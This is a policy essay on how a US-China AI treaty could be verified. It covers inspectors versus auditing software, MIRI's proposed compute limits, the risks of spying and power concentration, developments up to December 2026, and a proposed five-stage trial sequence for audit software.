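Rival states have usually preferred to inspect each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties supplied the inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time.

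These figures show what states agreed to, not necessarily what worked best, but they suggest that a treaty between the United States and China would probably start with national teams. There is a precedent for this. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. With national teams, each side trusts its own people and nobody has to build an organisation first. The drawback is that every accusation comes from a rival, so it is easy to dismiss.

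An international body can be more convincing than national teams, and it does not need a separate team for every pair of countries. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. Institutional inspectors have also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of national teams, a practice that suits auditing software.

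But AI would be a difficult subject for such a body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, so it keeps losing experienced people. Its 1997 rules still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, but AI inspectors would have to revise their rules continually.

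Both bodies also depend on governments in politically awkward cases. States have tended not to demand a "challenge" inspection when the suspect has a powerful friend. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new organisation in which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to accuse another. Automatic inspections make sense for a failure that has persisted through repeated tests, but not for raw sensor readings, which could produce a thousand false alarms an hour.

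Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI often confuse two models of nuclear verification. The IAEA inspects a country to see whether civilian material is being diverted to weapons. Arms control verification checks whether states are keeping an agreement with each other, and its methods range from stationing inspectors beside a factory to detecting explosions from thousands of miles away. A shared limit on American and Chinese training is an agreement between states, as in arms control. Checking a rule that data centres in other countries may run only approved models would be closer to the IAEA's job.

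Daley's secretariat seems the best place to start. It would employ people from both countries, who would follow one procedure and sign one report. Its weakness is that either side could block a decision, which is a reason to make repeat tests and larger samples automatic and to give each side a fixed number of inspections a year that it need not justify. As other countries with many AI chips joined, the secretariat could grow into something like the OPCW.

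Whatever the institution, the treaty should protect each state's ability to observe for itself. The Alva Myrdal Centre's data include ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 are in treaties between two states, but an AI treaty with many members would need such clauses too, because satellites and intelligence agencies are among the few ways to find an undeclared data centre.

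### Inspectors now or software later?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would begin with human inspectors. According to the *Summary* of its report on verification, inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately, but secure chips are not ready. MIRI also believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. If that is right, a false "pass" from immature software could be fatal, while an unnecessary shutdown would cost money and delay useful products. Even someone who put the chance of disaster at 10% might prefer the shutdown.

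The institute's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The example run, at 6×10^25 FLOP, would be 60 times the limit. Groups of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would be legal only in monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to those facilities while engineers developed monitoring built into the chips.

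Auditing software would still be needed under this treaty, but its task would be easier. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could replay the largest permitted run in full in 29 days, so the auditor would not have to sample segments and risk missing the ones where a prover cheated. The difficult part would be political. MIRI's draft acknowledges that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and inspectors permanently stationed beside the chips would see a great deal.

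*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, is more hopeful about letting training continue. Its estimate of a few years, given serious effort, depends on the separate verification devices and the neutral data centre described earlier. Neither seems to require a scientific breakthrough, and prototypes support that view. Letting companies keep training would also avoid the losses that tempt countries to leave a ban.

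The estimate of a few years assumes serious effort, and that is its weak point. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, Cankaya calls the field tiny and short of both talent and money. The few years will not begin until somebody pays for the work. If an emergency came before the software was ready, states would have to use inspectors, so they should train some now. Training them would also help the software, because people have to install the clusters, guard them and investigate when they fail.

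### Spying and the concentration of power

Some people in government will object to any monitoring that works. Daley builds on an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge another's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Information barriers reduce this risk but leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the risk again.

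AI makes the trade-off less stable because better analysis of the same records improves the chance of catching a cheat but also reveals more about honest work, as Daley points out. A stronger model in 2030 might be able to infer how a company had trained its products from a year of power readings that looked harmless in 2027. The safest response is to delete such readings as soon as the software has compared them with the declarations, though investigators may later wish they had them.

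Monitoring also appeals less to a country that is ahead in AI. If a short lead could become permanent, an agreement to warn each other about large training runs would weaken the leader's advantage. Daley therefore assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises, and does not claim that verification can create this common interest.

Beyond the risk of spying, a body that knew where every large group of AI chips was, and could have them stopped, would control much of the world's AI. MIRI's draft would give this authority to an Executive Council whose only members at first, and possibly for decades, would be the United States and China. Other countries would have to trust both. A government could also use the inspections to harass domestic companies it disliked or help ones it favoured.

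Auditing software can be fairly well protected against this kind of abuse because it answers only a few fixed questions, anybody can read its code, and it cannot stop a run. The chip registry, staff interviews and restrictions on research would have no comparable technical limits, so they would need courts, appeals and an expiry date that governments had to vote to extend. Cankaya suggests that verification could also guard against authoritarian uses of AI, such as identifying protesters. That might work for a government renting computers abroad, but a government that wanted to identify protesters at home would be unlikely to let inspectors in.

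### Where matters stand in December 2026

People who build AI are now asking for these tools. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It says the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this, as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

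The US and Chinese governments are talking, though mostly about easier subjects. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Within a week they had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

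Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary told reporters that they also agreed humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported terms include no way to check either promise. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

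The incident channel could still become useful for verification. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a joint review after each incident and a coordinating group with technical subgroups. Officials who had worked through a few accidents together would be better prepared to discuss a failed audit.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. In the paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih and colleagues, who include American and Chinese scholars, discuss three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop the technology so that both would trust it. They say the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. The paper is still progress, because Cankaya's workshop had found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for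 treaties.

In the United States, outside auditing is starting for domestic reasons. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they have also promised to set minimum internal standards for safety controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The audits may show how much access companies will tolerate, although these auditors will not report to China or count FLOP for a treaty. If a treaty arrives, auditors with experience of training records will be in demand.

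Little hardware for treaty verification exists. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is operating a test site with racks of H100s inside a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the site, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This independent testing is worth copying, because developers of security devices seldom judge their own work as harshly as others do.

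The other funding is mostly for people and early research. After a May workshop of more than 100 researchers and engineers, *AViD Workshop 2026* advertised quick research grants, an incubator for new organisations and $10,000 payments for winning proposals. According to the workshop report, many of the methods are not ready for use at scale.

Most of the rest exists only as a proposal, including the neutral data centre, Daley's secretariat and the global monitoring network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together, but it includes no budget for either.

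### An order of trials

Frontier AI companies will not let untested software read their weights, and governments should not punish anyone based on its results. Both could come to trust the software through five trials, each harder to pass than the last and with more serious consequences if something goes wrong.

| Trial | Setting | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open run | A public research cluster trains an open model on public data | 90,000 honest segments replayed with no unexplained mismatch |
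| 2. Attack | A few thousand chips at a research site, with a well-funded team trying to cheat | All 59 forged records detected, and no planted secret recovered outside |
| 3. Joint exercise | One site in the United States and one in China, with no valuable secrets | Both national teams identify the cause of at least 18 of 20 staged alarms within 30 days and miss no breach |
| 4. Silent running | One frontier site in each country, during a commercial run that includes reinforcement learning | Under 10% extra hardware and training time, 26 weekly reports on time, and no leak found |
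| 5. Trial service | Every large declared site in both countries | Six months in which the software catches every false test record and the parties resolve every alarm by the agreed deadline |

The first trial measures how often the software would wrongly flag an honest prover. If 90,000 replays produce no unexplained mismatch, the true mismatch rate is probably below one in 30,000, and fewer than 1% of honest 300-segment audits would fail. The trial need not be expensive, because the segments can be short and the model small. Since everything in the trial is public, outsiders can investigate any mismatch. Chinese and American researchers could begin the trial before their governments reach any agreement.

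The second trial uses 59 forgeries because software that caught only 95% of forgeries would have less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. The attackers should use as many different methods as they can, because 59 versions of one trick would prove much less. To avoid paying for 59 training runs, they could forge many records from one genuine run.

The third trial would test the institution as much as the machines. Referees would secretly arrange chip faults, bugs, late declarations and real breaches, and would sometimes switch the software off. Its model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The third trial is the first to need both governments' permission, so it is the most likely to cause a long delay.

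In the fourth trial, each company's results would go only to its own government. A company could then learn how much the audit slowed training and whether it leaked secrets, without revealing anything to a rival. The 10% limit on added training time would be hard to meet, because replay with exact arithmetic has added 13–50% in small experiments. Engineers would need faster routines before a frontier company could pass.

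During the fifth trial, the parties could start to rely on the results, but they should not impose penalties based on them until the trial ends. Daley's reference treaty would suit this period because it requires states to declare large training runs in advance but does not limit their size, so a mistake would lead to an awkward discussion rather than a shutdown.

If each trial took nine months, the sequence would last almost four years, which fits the estimate by Harack and colleagues. An emergency could come sooner, so inspectors should be ready to count chips and watch the doors from the beginning, and should leave a site only after the software there has passed the last trial.
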